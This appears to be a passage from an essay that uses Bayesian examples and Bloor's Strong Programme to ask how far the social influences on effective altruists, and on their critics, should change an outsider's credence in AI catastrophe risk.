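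Now suppose that friendships, jobs and grants make the group much more likely to believe in a danger that isn't real, raising the probability to 0.6. It will still believe in 90 real dangers, but also in 540 unreal ones. The outsider's credence should rise only to 90/630, or about 14%.

| Chance the group believes if the danger is real | Chance it believes if the danger is not real | Outsider's credence after hearing that it believes |
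|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 7% |

Social pressure would probably raise the first probability too, but it is already high. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.96 in the second row changes the result from 14% to 15%.

When the group is equally likely to believe in the danger whether or not it is real, its opinion is not evidence, and the outsider stays at 10%. The credence falls below 10% only in the last row, where the group is more likely to believe in the danger if it isn't real than if it is. Klement thought a critic would need to establish this rare kind of unreliability. A successful debunking argument therefore usually returns an outsider to their original credence and does not show that AI is safe.

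Doubts inside such a group are more informative than its agreement. If the group in the second row did not believe in the danger, the outsider's credence should fall from 10% to about 3%, a much bigger change than the rise to 14% if it did. So outsiders should pay more attention when researchers at the centre of the movement become less worried, as Garfinkel reported in 2020, than when they repeat what their colleagues think.

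None of this affects how much the arguments should persuade someone who examines them. Suppose the outsider ignores the group, reads its main argument, and judges that an argument this good would be three times as likely to exist if the danger were real than if it weren't. Their credence should rise from 10% to 25%, regardless of who wrote the argument or paid for it. They shouldn't then give the group's agreement full weight as additional evidence, since the group presumably believes partly because of the same argument.

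### Deferring and checking

The social origins of a belief matter most to people who have to take a group's word for it. If a researcher who distrusts effective altruists reruns one of their experiments and gets the same result, it makes no difference that the original researchers all live together and share a funder.

There are no past cases from which to calculate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and two people who know the same facts can give very different numbers. So an outsider who wants to use an estimate of 25% has to ask what sort of people produced it.

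Many arguments about AI risk combine both kinds of claim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires five things to happen, each with a probability of 80% if the earlier ones do. The chance of all five is about 33%, but it falls to about 8% if each probability is 60%. A reader can check whether the five steps would together cause a catastrophe, but can't easily check whether a step's probability is closer to 80% or 60%. Colleagues who would be surprised by a lower number could therefore nudge each estimate up a little and quadruple the final result without anybody making an obvious mistake, which is much how the consultant in Zhang's story went wrong.

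A sociological explanation casts more doubt on how effective altruists rank AI safety against other causes than on the claim that AI is dangerous, because the ranking relies even more on rough probabilities. To compare AI safety with bed nets, a donor has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how much another million dollars would reduce that chance. For the nets, trials have measured how many deaths they prevent. A donor can accept the basic case for worrying about AI after reading it, but still has to defer to somebody about whether AI safety deserves as much money as malaria.

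It is reasonable to defer to people who know more, as patients do with doctors even though few could check a diagnosis. But doctors treat many patients, and others can see how many recover, whereas nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Agreement from outsiders who reached their opinions independently can partly make up for the missing track record. Checking the arguments directly also has limits, because readers can only check those that somebody has written down.

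Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but doesn't justify abandoning it, and the sensible response is to investigate further. An effective altruist who realises that all their friends agree about AI is probably in this position. They could spend a month on the best opposing arguments, or pay somebody outside the movement to look for mistakes. If they never investigate, their confidence deserves less respect.

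### Explaining the critics too

People often attribute beliefs they share to evidence and beliefs they reject to social pressure. A member of the movement may say that effective altruists followed the arguments while academics protected their reputations, and a critic may say that the academics looked at the facts while effective altruists copied their friends.

The sociologist David Bloor objected to this habit in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), which set out the Strong Programme for studying scientific knowledge. The paper *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* summarises his four requirements. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs. They should explain true beliefs as well as false ones, and use "the same types of cause" to explain both. They should also be willing to apply the same methods to sociology itself.

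Bloor expected social causes to work alongside other kinds of cause, and progress in AI could be one of the others. A symmetrical account of a member who became worried in 2023 might include both ChatGPT and a group of worried friends. An account of the translator who told Trötzmüller in 2022 that machines still made mistakes should likewise include both what the translator had seen at work and what other translators thought.

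Critics of AI risk also have backgrounds, careers and funders that could influence their beliefs. Julia Wise realised that she had disliked the cause partly because it competed with global health. A researcher who has spent ten years studying discrimination by algorithms may not welcome the claim that extinction matters more. For a long time, academics who took AI risk seriously could expect their colleagues to find them odd. Superforecasters built their reputations on questions where it is often correct to predict that nothing dramatic will happen, which may lead them to underestimate something new.

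AI companies lose money if governments restrict their products, so their staff have a reason to think the products are safe. But some critics say companies exaggerate the danger to make their technology sound powerful. Both could be true of different companies, but if a critic explains either opinion by the desire for profit, that desire does little to explain why an executive holds one and not the other. Governments and their advisers also have interests, such as the Trump administration's race with China and David Sacks's investments in AI.

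*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines the practice of rejecting what other people say because they seem biased. As the title suggests, anyone who does this should also consider their own biases. For example, a sociologist who explains effective altruism by its friendships and donors should consider how their own colleagues and funders could bias them.

We can treat both sides alike and still recognise that one may be more biased than the other, or more likely to be right. Somebody with a fortune in AI shares has more at stake than a retired professor who has never invested in the industry. In an interview with Briatte (2007), Bloor described himself as a relativist, by which he meant above all someone who rejects absolutism. But people can follow his advice about explanation without sharing his view of knowledge. A historian who believes the germ theory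 of disease is true can use the same kinds of cause to explain why some doctors accepted it and others resisted it.

As the earlier calculation shows, an outsider who scrutinizes only the effective altruists can end up with too low a credence that the danger is real. Suppose the outsider's credence is 14% after hearing from effective altruists and discounting their opinion for social pressure. An AI company then announces that the danger isn't real. If the company would probably say so anyway, with probability 0.95 when there is no danger and 0.8 when there is, the outsider's credence should fall only to about 12%. But if the outsider treats the company as a neutral expert that would say this with probability 0.9 when there is no danger and only 0.1 when there is, it falls to about 2%.
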